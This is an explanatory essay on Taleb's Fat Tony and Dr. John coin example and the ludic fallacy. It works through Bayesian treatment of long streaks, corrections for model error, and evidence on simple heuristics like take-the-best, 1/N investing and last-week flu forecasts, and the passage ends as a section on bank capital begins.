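# Fat Tony heuristics and explicit models: when streetwise judgement beats formal analysis in forecasting and decisions

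## Who is Fat Tony, and what is claimed for his way of judging?

Fat Tony is a fictional New York dealer whom Nassim Nicholas Taleb, an essayist and former options trader, introduced in *The Black Swan* (2007), a book about rare events with large effects. Writers on risk and forecasting have since used his name for a style of judgement in which people decide quickly, rely on what they have learned from dealing with others, and distrust any rules somebody else supplies. Tony's opposite in the book is Dr. John, an engineer turned actuary, who calculates carefully within whatever rules a problem states.

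In chapter 9 Taleb asks both men to assume that a coin is fair, tells them that it has landed heads 99 times in a row, and asks for the odds of tails on the next toss. Dr. John calls the question trivial and answers one half, since the premise gives each side equal odds and makes the tosses independent. Tony answers "no more than 1 percent", according to the published text quoted in *Dr John and Fat Tony* (2018), a blog post about the dialogue. When Taleb reminds him of the premise, Tony replies that only a sucker would believe it and that the coin must be loaded.

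Tony thinks tails is nearly impossible, whereas someone committing the gambler's fallacy thinks tails is overdue after a run of heads. He and Dr. John disagree about how to treat the word "fair". In an exam, the coin's fairness is a given, but in a bar it is a man's claim, and 99 heads are evidence against it whose strength can be calculated with probability theory. Philippe Silberzahn, in *Fat Tony vs. Dr. John*, adds that Tony avoids a wrong answer more than he finds the right one. Tony cannot give the exact odds, and he doesn't need to know whether Taleb is lying or mistaken.

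Tony's working life matters to Taleb's argument, unlike most of the colour in his portraits (the tailored suits, the packed lunches). In *The Ludic Fallacy, or the Uncertainty of the Nerd*, a draft of the chapter, Tony starts in the back office of a New York bank in the early 1980s, moves on to small business loans, and learns what the big banks like to see on paper. His motto is "finding who the sucker is", and the sucker is often a bank. He buys property out of bankruptcy proceedings because he has noticed that a bank employee selling a house does not care about it as an owner would. A survey of the house would miss this, since it is a fact about the seller.

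A heuristic is a rule of judgement that uses little information and ignores the rest. Tony's heuristic is streetwise because he learned it from dealing with people, and it concerns who gains, who is fooling whom and whether anyone is breaking the rules. Taleb concedes that Dr. John would beat Tony in an IQ test or any academic setting, but says Tony would win in "any other possible ecological, real-life, situation", which is a broad claim to base on one example about a coin.

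### The ludic fallacy and the casino

Taleb calls Dr. John's mistake the ludic fallacy, from the Latin for games. It means treating real uncertainty as if it had the known rules and odds of a game. The published book's *Glossary* describes it as "basing studies of chance on the narrow world of games and dice", and adds that real life has a further layer of uncertainty about what the rules are. A roulette player can compute the odds, and nobody alters the wheel halfway through the evening so that one number comes up 95% of the time. In real life, people have to discover the odds, and the rules can change while they do. Taleb credits a colleague, Mark Spitznagel, with a version from combat sports. Fighters who train for competition learn to ignore whatever the rules forbid, such as a kick to the groin or a hidden knife, so a gold medallist may be unusually vulnerable in the street.

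Taleb's main illustration is a casino. A think tank sponsored by the US Defense Department had invited him to a symposium on risk in Las Vegas, where he planned to argue that a casino was the wrong place to learn about uncertainty. He then heard about the host casino's own losses. By his account, the casino had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on gambling theory and on surveillance against cheats. Ordinary luck was little threat to it because it spread its risk over many tables and only had to control the few high rollers who could swing several million dollars.

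The casino's worst losses and near misses came from outside its gambling model. A tiger maimed a performer in the Siegfried & Roy show, which Taleb estimates cost around $100 million. A contractor who was injured during building work and insulted by the settlement offer tried to dynamite the casino. An employee who was supposed to send the tax authorities forms on gamblers' winnings hid the forms in boxes under his desk. Kidnappers took the owner's daughter, and the owner broke gambling law by taking the ransom from the casino's cash. By Taleb's back-of-the-envelope estimate, such events outweighed the risks inside the gambling model by close to 1000 to 1. The draft mentions six of these events but describes only four, gives no working for the ratio, and includes disasters that never happened, such as the explosion, in the count.

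The casino is recognizable from the show as the Mirage, and some of this can be checked against newspaper reports. According to the Las Vegas Sun's *MGM MIRAGE profit falls*, after the tiger attack the owners expected a one-time charge of $4 million, $2.5 million of lost cash flow that quarter, and up to $12.5 million the next year if nothing replaced the show. At that rate, losses from an empty theatre would take more than seven years to reach $100 million. An analyst quoted in Travel Weekly's *Fate of Siegfried & Roy show in question* put the show's revenue at about $44 million a year and thought insurance on the performers could make up for lost ticket sales.

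An insurer had already considered and priced the risk of such a kidnapping. The Los Angeles Times' *Lloyds of London May Repay Wynn for Daughter's Ransom* reported that the owner held a policy against the kidnapping of company executives and their families. The ransom was $1.45 million.

Taleb calls the hidden forms "truly impossible to predict" and says the resulting fine was undisclosed. The $5 million fine, for about 15,000 unfiled reports, was public and was the largest that Nevada's gaming regulators had ever levied. According to the Las Vegas Sun's *Mirage pays 5 million fine for cash violations*, the casino's lawyer told the regulators that its internal auditors should have caught the failure, and the company then switched to unannounced audits. Some evidence supports Taleb's view that the failure was hard to predict. The employee had filled in the forms accurately but never mailed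 them, and neither the auditors nor state officials noticed. Five years later, the Las Vegas Sun reported, a jury awarded $4.5 million to the finance chief whom the company had fired over the affair, after his lawyers argued that nobody could have foreseen it.

The company's gambling losses make the ratio look even less plausible. In the quarter before the tiger attack, its profit fell by 32%, from $69.6 million to $47.2 million, partly because the Bellagio, a sister casino, won a smaller share of its gamblers' bets. If luck at the tables explained only a tenth of that fall, it would still account for over $2 million, and a ratio of 1000 to 1 would require more than $2 billion of losses from tigers, bombs and paperwork.

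The statistician R. Lund, in a 2007 review excerpted in MacTutor's *Reviews of Taleb's Black Swan*, accepted Taleb's general point but asked "exactly what is being modelled?" A gambling model prices bets, so it isn't defective for leaving out tigers. A manager commits the fallacy by treating that model as a picture of everything that could cost the company money. The Mirage's managers were not quite that naive, since they had bought kidnap insurance and had even considered the tiger leaping into the audience, though not its turning on the man who had reared it. The ratio should therefore be dropped, but it is still true that some serious losses had little to do with the risks on which the casino had spent most of its money and attention.

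### Three claims in one story

The case for Tony's judgement has three parts, and each could be true without the others.

1. It notices what models leave out. The coin is the example. A test would mix cases in which a model's assumptions have quietly failed with cases in which they hold, and count the mistaken warnings as well as the catches.

2. It is fast. In the draft Tony says of the Dr. Johns he met in banking: "They think way too slow." Speed is easy to measure, but it is worth having only if accuracy survives the hurry.

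3. It is accurate about people's motives. Here the example is the bank employees. A test would ask people who is lying, or who stands to gain, in cases where the facts later came out.

The casino example bears on only half of the first claim. It includes losses that a gambling model omitted, but no Fat Tony who saw them coming. Reading motives would not have helped with the tiger. The man with the boxes had no obvious motive either. Officials had no evidence that he had tried to launder money, so asking who gained would probably have led nowhere. Only the aggrieved contractor looks like someone whose motive Tony might have spotted.

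Another objection is that Tony wins because Taleb wrote the story. Taleb chose the 99 heads, composed both answers, and never tosses the coin for the hundredth time. Another author could have made the coin fair and had Tony lose the bet. Dr. John is also an unfair example of his profession. P. H. Westfall and J. M. Hilbe, then editors of *The American Statistician*, complained in a piece that MacTutor also excerpts that Taleb had observed a few statisticians who avoid outliers and generalised to all of them. A thought experiment can expose an assumption that people tend to overlook, but it can't establish how often people like Tony are right, because the reader never sees the cases where Tony suspected a trick and was wrong.

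Taleb's reply to the statisticians was much milder than the story. He wrote that the book criticises statistics only in a narrow but consequential set of circumstances, and he praised the field's success with measurement errors, gambling theory and thermodynamics.

Scott Alexander argues in his *Book Review* of *The Black Swan* that common sense is also a form of inference, only hidden, and so has the same problems as abstract theory. Tony's deals are a sample, which may not include a rare disaster. Alexander imagines a bet in sunny California in which one friend receives $1 on every dry day and pays $1,000 on every wet one. For months, anyone judging by results would think him clever. Dr. John could see the problem on the first morning by calculating that the friend loses in the long run if it rains on more than about one day in a thousand.

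### Gut feeling, simple rule, explicit model

In *Nassim Taleb's Black Swan*, a critic complains that "judgment", offered as the alternative to a model, seems better with hindsight but can't be defined in advance. The critic was leading a project on Value-at-Risk, a standard measure of how much a portfolio might lose, when Taleb first attacked the method. The complaint will hold as long as "judgement" is used to mean several different things.

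Buying a used car shows the difference between a gut feeling, a simple rule and an explicit model. One buyer dislikes something about the seller, cannot say what, and walks away on that gut feeling. Another follows a simple rule and never buys from anyone who refuses an independent inspection. A simple rule is a heuristic written down exactly enough that anyone can apply it and get the same answer. A third uses an explicit model, estimating what the car is worth from its age, mileage, service history and the prices of similar cars, then subtracting the cost of likely repairs. An explicit model is a forecast built from stated assumptions, variables and calculations that others can inspect.

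The three can disagree about the same car. The inspection rule ignores mileage, and the price estimate ignores the seller's behaviour unless somebody adds it. A model can include incentives, or the chance that a coin is crooked. Tony judges the coin by gut feeling, but his verdict could be turned into the simple rule "after 20 identical tosses, stop believing that the coin is fair".

If a two-line rule predicts better than an elaborate statistical model, that result supports rules that somebody wrote down and tested. It doesn't support trusting the buyer's bad feeling, because nobody has checked what his feeling responds to or whether he would have it again tomorrow about the same seller.

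### Keeping score

Checking any of this means counting hits and misses, for which forecasters have some standard terms.

The base rate is how often something happens in the relevant class of cases. If 50 of every 1,000 used cars in a town have a doctored mileage reading, the base rate is 5%. A buyer who assumes that every seller cheats will catch all 50. He will also raise 950 false alarms by accusing sellers whose readings are accurate, but his friends will mostly hear about the 50 he caught.

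Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Suppose the buyer looks at 20 cars and calls each one "80% likely" to be doctored. If 16 of them are, he is well calibrated; if only 10 are, he is overconfident. Good calibration can still be useless. If 5% of the cars in town are doctored, someone who gives every car a 5% chance is perfectly calibrated, but his forecasts don't help him choose between two of them. Alexander admits he doesn't know whether learning to be well calibrated cures the ludic fallacy or is an example of it. His doubt seems fair, because a forecaster's record under one set of rules may be a poor guide once the rules change.

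The Brier score combines these virtues in one number. It is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives 80% to something that happens and 30% to something that does not scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 on the first and (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09 on the second, an average of 0.065. Answering 50% every time scores 0.25 whatever happens. The score does not include the stakes, which matter more than the probability alone, as Taleb argues in *Real Life Is Not A Casino* (2008).

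Dr. John scores 0.25 whichever way the coin lands. Tony, who gives tails a 1% chance, scores 0.0001 if it lands heads and about 0.98 if it lands tails. Over many such coins, Tony scores better than Dr. John as long as tails comes up less than about a quarter of the time. If crooked coins always land heads and the rest are fair, Tony can be wrong about up to roughly half the coins and still do better.

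## When should you stop believing a model's assumptions?

Tony's answer and Dr. John's both follow from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. They differ only because Tony allows for the possibility that the coin is unfair and Dr. John does not.

To compare two explanations, start with the odds between them before the evidence arrives (the prior odds). Then multiply by how many times likelier the evidence is under one explanation than under the other. Suppose that one coin in a million has heads on both sides and all the others are fair. A two-headed coin always lands heads and a fair one does so half the time, so each head doubles the odds that the coin is two-headed. After n heads those odds are about 2ⁿ to a million. Tails can come next only if the coin is fair, and then its chance is one half, so

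P(tails next) = ½ × 1 / (1 + 2ⁿ / 1,000,000).

Ten heads in a row multiply the odds that the coin is two-headed by 1,024, which brings the probability to about one in a thousand and leaves the chance of tails on the next flip at almost 50%. Twenty heads multiply the odds by 1,048,576, so a fair coin and a two-headed coin are about equally likely, and the chance of tails falls to 24%. After 26 or more heads, it is under 1%.

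Tony's actual figure follows from a different assumption, that every possible bias is equally likely, from a coin that never lands heads to one that always does. Statisticians call this a uniform prior. The chance of tails after 99 heads is then the average chance of tails over all the biases, weighting each bias θ by θ⁹⁹, its chance of producing 99 heads. This gives (1/100 − 1/101) ÷ (1/100) = 1/101, or just under 1%. After n heads, the chance of tails is 1/(n + 2).

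| Heads in a row | Tails next, if one coin in a million is two-headed | Tails next, if every bias is equally likely |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 8% |
| 20 | 24% | 4.5% |
| 26 | 0.7% | 3.6% |
| 99 | under 1 in a trillion trillion | 0.99% |

The match with "no more than 1 percent" is probably a coincidence, because the uniform prior describes pocket change poorly. *Fair Coins Tend to Land on the Same Side They Started* (2023), a study of 350,757 coin flips, mentions the view that a biased coin is a "statistical unicorn", often discussed but never seen. Physical models of the toss support that view as long as the coin isn't bent and doesn't spin on the ground. Anyone who put the chance of tails at 8% after ten heads from an ordinary coin would therefore be badly wrong. A coin that seems loaded is more likely to have two heads, or to be a normal coin tossed by someone who has practised controlling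 the result.

### A stipulation or a claim

Dr. John has a good defence because Taleb told him to assume the coin was fair. That assumption sets the prior probability of a two-headed coin at zero, and multiplying zero by the likelihood ratio of 2⁹⁹ from 99 heads still gives zero, so the answer stays at one half however many heads come up. Tony's answer was sensible, but he dropped the assumption and so answered a different question from the one Taleb asked.

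It is also useful to be able to reason from a premise you find unbelievable. In *Doctor John and Fat Tony*, the blogger jack (2016) points out that relativity and quantum mechanics are true even though they conflict with common sense, and that people have to take such premises seriously to see what follows from them. Flat-earthers, in jack's view, are Fat Tonys who trust everyday experience too much.

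How much to trust someone's report that a coin is fair depends on how they know, and on whether they would say the same thing if it were false. jack puts the chance of being wrong at less than one in a million for someone who has tested the coin, checked that it has two different sides and tossed it alone in a room, so even 20 heads in a row should leave that person roughly undecided. Tony's habit of asking who gains is partly sound, because a stranger taking bets would call the coin fair whether or not it was, so his assurance should not change the odds we give.

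In 2001 a shop clerk in Ontario kept a customer's $250,000 winning lottery ticket. *Statistics and the Ontario Lottery Retailer Scandal* (Rosenthal, 2013) describes how Rosenthal analysed prize records for a television programme whose producers wondered whether there had been similar cases. People who worked in shops selling tickets had won about 200 of the province's 5,713 major prizes between 1999 and 2006. Given how many sellers there were and how much they spent on tickets, Rosenthal expected about 57. The probability of 200 or more wins by luck was less than one in a trillion trillion trillion trillion. The provincial lottery corporation denied that there was significant fraud and insisted that the clerk's case was isolated. The ombudsman then investigated and concluded that the corporation had paid out millions of dollars on dishonest claims. The suspicion came from journalists, but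 Dr. John could have done the calculation that supported it.

That probability is correct only if 57 is the right expected number, a condition that Rosenthal says reporters sometimes forgot. Under the corporation's largest estimates of how many sellers there were and how heavily they played, the expected number rises to 123 and the probability to just under one in seven billion. Changing those two inputs makes the probability more than a trillion trillion trillion times larger, though luck is still not a serious explanation.

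### Adding the chance that the model is wrong

Any probability that comes out of a model has the same condition attached. To remove it, add up the two ways in which the event could happen:

P(event) = P(event | model right) × P(model right) + P(event | model wrong) × P(model wrong)

The upright bar means "given that". For example, after the coin has landed heads 20 times, there is a 49% chance that the fair-coin model is right, in which case the chance of tails is 50%, and a 51% chance that the coin has two heads, in which case tails is impossible. The overall chance of tails on the next toss is therefore 24%.

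*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) applies the formula to scientific reports on catastrophic risks. Suppose a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader finds the argument solid and gives it only a one in a thousand chance of containing a serious flaw. If it is flawed, the reader still puts the chance of catastrophe at only one in a thousand. The first term of the formula is then about 0.000000001 and the second is 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the published figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

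One in a thousand is a reasonable estimate of how often scientific arguments are wrong. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one in a thousand and one in a hundred biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones, and a paper can be wrong without being retracted. Physicists make such mistakes too. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7.

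The paper's main case is the safety of particle colliders. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in the United States, physicists considered whether it might create "strange matter" that would convert the whole planet into more strange matter. One influential analysis used an argument with about 30 steps to put the risk below two in a billion per year. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%. The risk of disaster from a flawed argument would then exceed the published figure unless the chance of disaster, given an error, was below about one in 1.5 million.

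Almost everything therefore depends on P(event | model wrong), and Ord and colleagues admit that nobody has much idea what value to give it. To the objection that a flaw might just as well mean the risk is lower, they reply that when an estimate is already close to zero, almost any other value is higher. This tells us which way to correct the estimate, but not by how much. A flawed argument for a collider's safety also doesn't make the collider dangerous. Two researchers did find a flaw in the strange-matter analysis after the machine had been running for five years. The analysis had not accounted for the fact that if our planet had been destroyed, nobody would be here to observe it. The corrected bound was less than one in a trillion per year, which is lower than the original, though the correction rests on further modelling.

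Michelangelo Mangano, a physicist at CERN, home of the Large Hadron Collider, objected when Ord presented the argument. "I can apply that estimate of a 1-in-1,000 chance to everything," Mangano said, according to Reason's *A 1-in-1,000 Chance of Gotterdammerung*. Ord replied that the analysis applied only to experiments that could threaten humanity's existence. High stakes are a reason to do the calculation, but they don't help anyone choose the numbers. The paper's example of dropping a pencil is a better reply. Nobody knows of a mechanism by which a dropped pencil could destroy the world, so not dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two risks cancel.

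Mangano's own figure was also hard to defend. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) records that in a talk at Oxford the physicist spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster at the collider. A calculation can produce a number that small, but no human argument is reliable enough to justify that much confidence. A second argument helps if it could survive the failure of the first. The collider's safety analysis, which Mangano co-wrote, had three layers. Black holes should evaporate at once. If they don't, they should be unable to shed their electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have shown that charged ones are harmless. If both of those arguments are wrong, either the black holes would take longer than the planet's natural lifetime to consume it, or similar ones would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

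Correcting for the chance that a model is wrong makes little difference to most everyday forecasts. A small chance of error might move a 10% risk to 10.001%. The correction matters when the model's probability is very close to 0% or 100%. Alexander's *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* describes an election model that gives the incumbent more than 999,999,999 chances in a billion. If there is a 1% chance that the model is broken, and a broken model leaves the race even, the challenger's chance is about 0.5%, some five million times the model's figure.

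### Seeing a fix where there is none

Someone who learns to question a model's assumptions may start to suspect fair coins too. A fair coin lands heads ten times in a row in about one of every 1,024 sequences of ten tosses. Falk and Konold (1997), in *Making Sense of Randomness*, reviewed experiments in which people rated sequences as most random when they switched between heads and tails more often than chance would produce. Real coin tosses therefore look too streaky to people. *Why Are People Bad At Randomness* describes how people often judge randomly generated sequences to be biased towards one side and towards repetition.

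People who see a streak may suspect a trick, but they may also assume that many attempts came before it. Oppenheimer and Monin (2009), in *The retrospective gambler's fallacy*, asked 108 students to imagine walking into a room where a man tosses a coin five times. Students who read that all five tosses were heads guessed, on average, that he had already tossed it 16.2 times. For three heads and two tails, the average guess was 8.7. The five tosses carry no information about earlier ones, so the guesses should have been the same. With dice the gap was wider, at 34.2 earlier rolls before three sixes and 3.2 before two sixes and a three. The students seem to have felt that a streak needs explaining, and the question offered them a long session as the explanation. The experiment doesn't show how many would have suspected cheating if the question had offered that explanation instead.

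People also misjudge how much a streak proves. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, by Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, found that people conclude too much from weak evidence and too little from strong evidence in laboratory experiments, sports betting and financial markets. The same person could well accuse a dealer after five heads and be too slow to accuse him after 30. In the experiments in *Detecting Regime Shifts* (2005), the process behind the data sometimes changed. People overreacted most in stable settings with noisy signals, and underreacted most in unstable settings with precise ones. A regulated roulette wheel is stable and noisy, so suspicious people should expect to raise the most false alarms there.

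The strength of the evidence from a streak also depends on how many sequences the onlooker watched. Suppose 1,000 people each toss a coin ten times and exactly one gets ten heads. An onlooker who chose that person beforehand and watched nobody else should multiply the odds that he has a two-headed coin by 1,024. An onlooker who watched everybody should multiply the odds that there is a cheat in the room by only 1.024, because one cheat would be certain to get ten heads, but 1,000 honest people would each have a 1 in 1,024 chance of doing so. In effect, the strength of the evidence is divided by the number of sequences. The ten heads are then almost no evidence of cheating, but Tony's 99 heads would still be very strong evidence among a trillion sequences, since 2⁹⁹ divided by a trillion is more than 10¹⁷.

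News reports pick out amazing coincidences from a very large number of events. On 1 October 2022 the winning numbers in a Philippine lottery were 9, 18, 27, 36, 45 and 54, and 433 people shared the jackpot. That draw had a chance of about 1 in 29 million, the same as any other. Scientific American's *How math can reveal lottery fraud* follows an analysis by the mathematician Terence Tao, who asked whether any kind of rigging would make this particular draw likelier. Corrupt officials who picked numbers at random would be no more likely than an honest machine to produce this set, and careful ones would avoid it as too conspicuous. A faulty machine that favoured patterns would explain the draw better, but the next draw had no pattern. The number of winners is less surprising than it looks, because the six numbers lie on a diagonal of the ticket and many people choose numbers by pattern. UTS's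 *Can 433 people win a lottery jackpot?* mentions a similar spike of winners in Britain in 2018, when five of the six numbers were multiples of seven.

In Ontario, by contrast, the suspected fraud would have made the observed data more likely, since clerks who steal winning tickets will win too often. An outcome that is very unlikely if everyone is honest is evidence of cheating only if cheating would have made it more likely.

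### What Bayes' rule does not provide

The mathematics does not require a prior of one in a million for a crooked coin. The chance of tails would drop below 1% after 13 straight heads if one coin in a hundred were two-headed, and after 36 if one in a billion were. People with different priors can therefore honestly disagree about a run of 20 heads, but hardly about a run of 99. Any records of how often people cheat in similar settings would narrow the range of priors. Scientific American says that without inside knowledge, the choice of prior for the Philippine lottery is subjective.

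After rejecting a model, you also need a forecast to replace it. *miracles and why not to believe them*, a post on the forum LessWrong, discusses a telepathy experiment whose results had a probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹³⁹ if the subject was guessing. The subject may have cheated, somebody may have shuffled the cards badly, or the person recording the results may have made a mistake. If these explanations are left out, telepathy easily beats guessing as an explanation. Each of them also implies a different forecast for the next session. People seem to handle judging explanations and revising forecasts differently, too. Fan, Liang and Peng (2024), in *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating*, found that participants given the same information underreacted when judging the state of the world and overreacted when revising their forecasts.

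Tony rejects the 50% and replaces it with his own estimate at the same time. In *The Ludic Fallacy, or the Uncertainty of the Nerd*, Taleb explains Tony's answer as meaning that a false premise is far more likely than 99 heads from a fair coin. That is correct, and it justifies rejecting the 50%. But to put the chance of tails at "no more than 1 percent", Tony also has to assume that whatever produced the 99 heads will continue. It will if the coin has two heads. But a man who can control his toss and is taking bets might throw 99 heads as bait, then produce tails once there is enough money on heads.

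## How can a rule that ignores information out-predict a full model?

Someone who no longer trusts a model still needs a forecast, and the simplest replacement is a rule that uses one or two facts. Such rules sometimes predict better than a model that uses all the available information, even when nobody is cheating and the model has no obvious mistake. Modellers estimate a model's settings from past data, and the more settings it has, the more easily it fits accidents of the past along with the lasting pattern.

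Goldstein and Gigerenzer (2009), in *Fast and frugal forecasting*, show this with the weather. They took New York's average temperature on each day of 2004 and drew best-fitting curves through the data. The curves were polynomials, which add up powers of the day number x:

temperature = c + w₁x + w₂x² + w₃x³ + …

A 4th-degree polynomial has terms up to x⁴, with five constants to set. A 25th-degree polynomial has 26, so it can bend far more often. The 25th-degree curve missed the 2004 temperatures by 4.3°F on average, compared with 5.1°F for the 4th-degree curve.

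Goldstein and Gigerenzer then used the same curves to forecast 2005. This was an out-of-sample test, meaning a test on data not used to fit the curves. The 4th-degree curve now had the smallest error, and beyond it the errors grew as the curves became more complex. The more complex curves were overfitting, which means they followed chance variation as well as the seasonal pattern. A mild week in one January can bend a flexible curve, but there is no reason to expect another on the same dates next year. The 2nd- and 3rd-degree curves also did worse than the 4th, because they were too stiff to follow the seasons.

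### Bias, variance and noise

The average squared error of a forecasting method splits into three parts:

error = bias² + variance + noise

Suppose 1,000 people each fit the same kind of curve to a different sample of past days. Bias is the gap between their average forecast and the true value. Variance is the average squared distance of their forecasts from that average. Noise is the part of the weather that no method can predict.

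Suppose the true value for some date is 50°F. A crude rule forecasts 53°F whatever sample it is given, so its bias is 3, its variance is zero, and its squared error is 9 plus noise. A flexible model is right on average but typically misses by 5 degrees in either direction, so its squared error is 25 plus noise, which is larger than the rule's. With four times as much data, the model's variance would fall to roughly a quarter, or 6.25, and its error would be smaller than the rule's.

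In *Homo Heuristicus*, Gigerenzer and Brighton invented temperatures that followed a 3rd-degree polynomial, so they knew the true pattern. They then fitted curves to samples of 30 noisy observations. 2nd-degree curves predicted better than 10th-degree curves, even though only the 10th-degree curves could match the true pattern.

### Take-the-best

Gigerenzer's best-known simple rule, take-the-best, decides which of two things scores higher on some measure. It needs a list of yes-or-no clues, called cues, and the validity of each one. If one town has a university and the other does not, and the university town is the larger in 70 out of 100 such pairs, the validity of that cue is 70%. The rule has three steps:

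1. Go through the cues in order of validity, starting with the highest.
2. Stop at the first cue on which the two things differ.
3. Choose the one that this cue favours, and ignore all the other cues.

Here is an invented example, in which the question is which town has more people.

| Cue | Validity | Town A | Town B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regional capital | 90% | no | no |
| Top-division football team | 85% | yes | no |
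| University | 70% | no | yes |
| Airport | 65% | no | yes |

Neither town is a regional capital, so that cue doesn't help. Town A has the football team, so take-the-best picks A and stops. Tallying, a rule that counts the cues for each town and gives them equal weight, picks B by two to one.

Stopping early doesn't change the choice in this case. The football team favours A by 85 to 15, or about 5.7 to 1. The university and the airport favour B by 70 to 30 and 65 to 35, which multiply to about 4.3 to 1 if the cues are independent, so A is still the better bet. If both had been 75% valid, they would have favoured B by 9 to 1, and take-the-best would have chosen the less likely town. But universities and airports tend to be in the same places, so multiplying their odds usually overstates the evidence for B.

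Gigerenzer and Brighton report a comparison across 20 data sets, on questions such as which of two Chicago high schools has the higher dropout rate. Multiple regression, the standard statistical method, estimates the best weight for every cue. It fitted the known cases best, but take-the-best and tallying both predicted new cases better. Take-the-best used 2.4 cues on average, compared with 7.7 for the other two methods. The researchers described the design to experienced decision theorists, who usually guessed that take-the-best would do 5 to 10 percentage points worse than regression.

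These results come largely from the people who proposed the rule, and others have tested it more stringently. One group found that neural networks and similar methods overtook take-the-best once they could learn from more than about 40% of the cases. Brighton replied that the group had included the learning cases in the final test, which rewards overfitting. In his reanalysis, take-the-best won at every sample size. Gigerenzer and Brighton also built an artificial world that should have suited the rule perfectly, where the cues were unrelated and each outweighed all the later ones combined. Take-the-best had no bias there, but it lost to a variant that accounted for dependencies between cues, because the variant had lower variance.

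### Dividing money equally

In 1952 the economist Harry Markowitz worked out how to choose the portfolio with the best trade-off between average return and volatility. The calculation requires each asset's true average return and volatility, and how each pair of assets moves together. For 25 assets, investors have to estimate 350 numbers from past returns. Investors who follow the 1/N rule, which puts an equal share into each asset, don't have to estimate any of them.

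DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009), in *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, compared 1/N with 14 optimising models on seven sets of monthly returns. Several models include corrections to limit estimation error. None was consistently better than 1/N on return per unit of risk (the Sharpe ratio), the value of the returns to a cautious investor, or the amount of trading required.

*1/N* (2006), their earlier draft, gives an example with two assets. Both have a true average return of 8% a year and volatility of 20%, and they move almost in step, with a correlation of 0.99. The best portfolio puts half the money in each. But if an investor estimates the first asset's return at 9%, the formula gives a portfolio with 635% of the money in that asset and a 535% bet against the other. Because the assets move so closely together, this combination appears to earn the extra percentage point at little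 risk. Even with ten years of data, the estimated returns of two such assets would differ by a percentage point or more about a quarter of the time.

DeMiguel and colleagues estimate that the basic optimiser would need more than 3,000 months of data to beat 1/N with 25 assets, and more than 6,000 months with 50. Investors typically use 60 or 120 months. Yuan and Zhou (2023), in *Why Naive 1/N Diversification Is Not So Naive*, derive almost the same figures from theory, assuming that 1/N achieves 85% of the best possible Sharpe ratio. But if 1/N achieved only half of the best possible ratio, their formula would give about 430 months for 25 assets, or 36 years instead of 250.

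The result has held up fairly well. Gelmini and Uberti (2024), in *The equally weighted portfolio still remains a challenging benchmark*, repeated the study with data up to 2023, adding the 2008 crisis and the pandemic. Again no strategy beat 1/N on every dataset, though more of them beat it on at least one than in the original study. The basic optimiser's Sharpe ratio was 0.42 against 0.19 for 1/N on one collection of 24 portfolios, but 0.06 against 0.22 on a set of industry portfolios. To choose the better method each time, an investor would have had to know in advance which kind of market they faced.

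1/N also leaves open the important decision of which assets to hold, since it only divides the money equally among those on the list. Most of the assets in these tests were already diversified, such as whole industries or national stock indexes. Holding equal shares in 25 individual companies picked on someone's advice would be a different strategy.

### Last week's flu

In 2008 Google launched Flu Trends, which used people's searches to estimate how many visits to American doctors were for flu. Its engineers started with 50 million search terms and kept 45. The system matched official figures closely at first but missed the swine flu outbreak of 2009. Google then expanded the model to about 160 terms, but the larger model overestimated flu in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011 to September 2013. Google shut it down in 2015 after two more revisions.

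Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues (2022), in *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence*, compared its whole record with a rule they call the recency heuristic, which has no settings and predicts that this week's share of flu-related visits will equal the latest official weekly figure. The table adds results from their later reply to critics. Errors are in percentage points, averaged over the weeks from March 2007 to August 2015.

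| Forecast | Average error |
|---|---|
| Last week's figure plus 44% of its latest change | 0.17 |
| Last week's figure plus all of its latest change | 0.19 |
| Last week's figure | 0.20 |
| Regression on last week's figure | 0.20 |
| Google Flu Trends | 0.38 |
| The figure from a year earlier | 0.73 |
| Always zero | 1.80 |

The year-earlier rule is just as simple as the recency heuristic but did almost four times worse, so simplicity alone explains little of the heuristic's success. Last week's figure worked because flu changes gradually from week to week but differs a lot from year to year.

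The official figures also change after publication, so a forecaster at the time would have had only the first version. When Katsikopoulos and colleagues used first-release data for the weeks where it was available, the recency heuristic's error rose to 0.27 and Google's to 0.42. Regression, at 0.24, was now slightly more accurate than the heuristic.

Flu Trends was also more up to date than the official figures, an advantage these numbers leave out. Google updated its estimate daily, while the official figure for each week appeared on the Friday of the next. On a Monday, the latest official number was already two weeks old. The heuristic also depends on thousands of doctors' reports, so a country without a system for collecting them could not use it.

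Several forecasters published commentaries on the paper, and the authors answered them in *Reply to commentaries on "Transparent modelling of influenza incidence"*. Jennifer Castle pointed to studies in which complex models adapted to change better than simple ones, but she also proved a result in the heuristic's favour. Suppose flu has made up about 2% of visits for years, and a new strain raises the average to 5%. A model fitted to the earlier years keeps pulling its forecasts back towards 2%. The recency heuristic misses the change in the first week, but after that its forecasts are right on average.

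Souhaib Ben Taieb and Kathryn Taylor suggested averaging several models so that their errors partly cancel, and training machine-learning models on many sets of data at once. They also wanted forecasts to include a range, which a hospital would need when deciding how many beds to keep free. Others worried about how well the heuristic would forecast further ahead. In their reply, the authors agreed that ranges are needed and that complex models may predict better in stable conditions. They also tested a proposal from another researcher, Green, to add a damped version of the latest trend to the heuristic. That forecast, at the top of the table, does slightly better than the original. None of the simple rules in the table can estimate what would happen if schools closed, which a model of how the disease spreads is at least designed to do.

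### Bank capital and the people being measured

A bank's capital is the money its owners stand to lose before its depositors and other lenders do. Regulators use two ratios to compare it with the bank's assets. The leverage ratio divides capital by total assets, and the risk-weighted ratio does the same after scaling each asset by its supposed riskiness.

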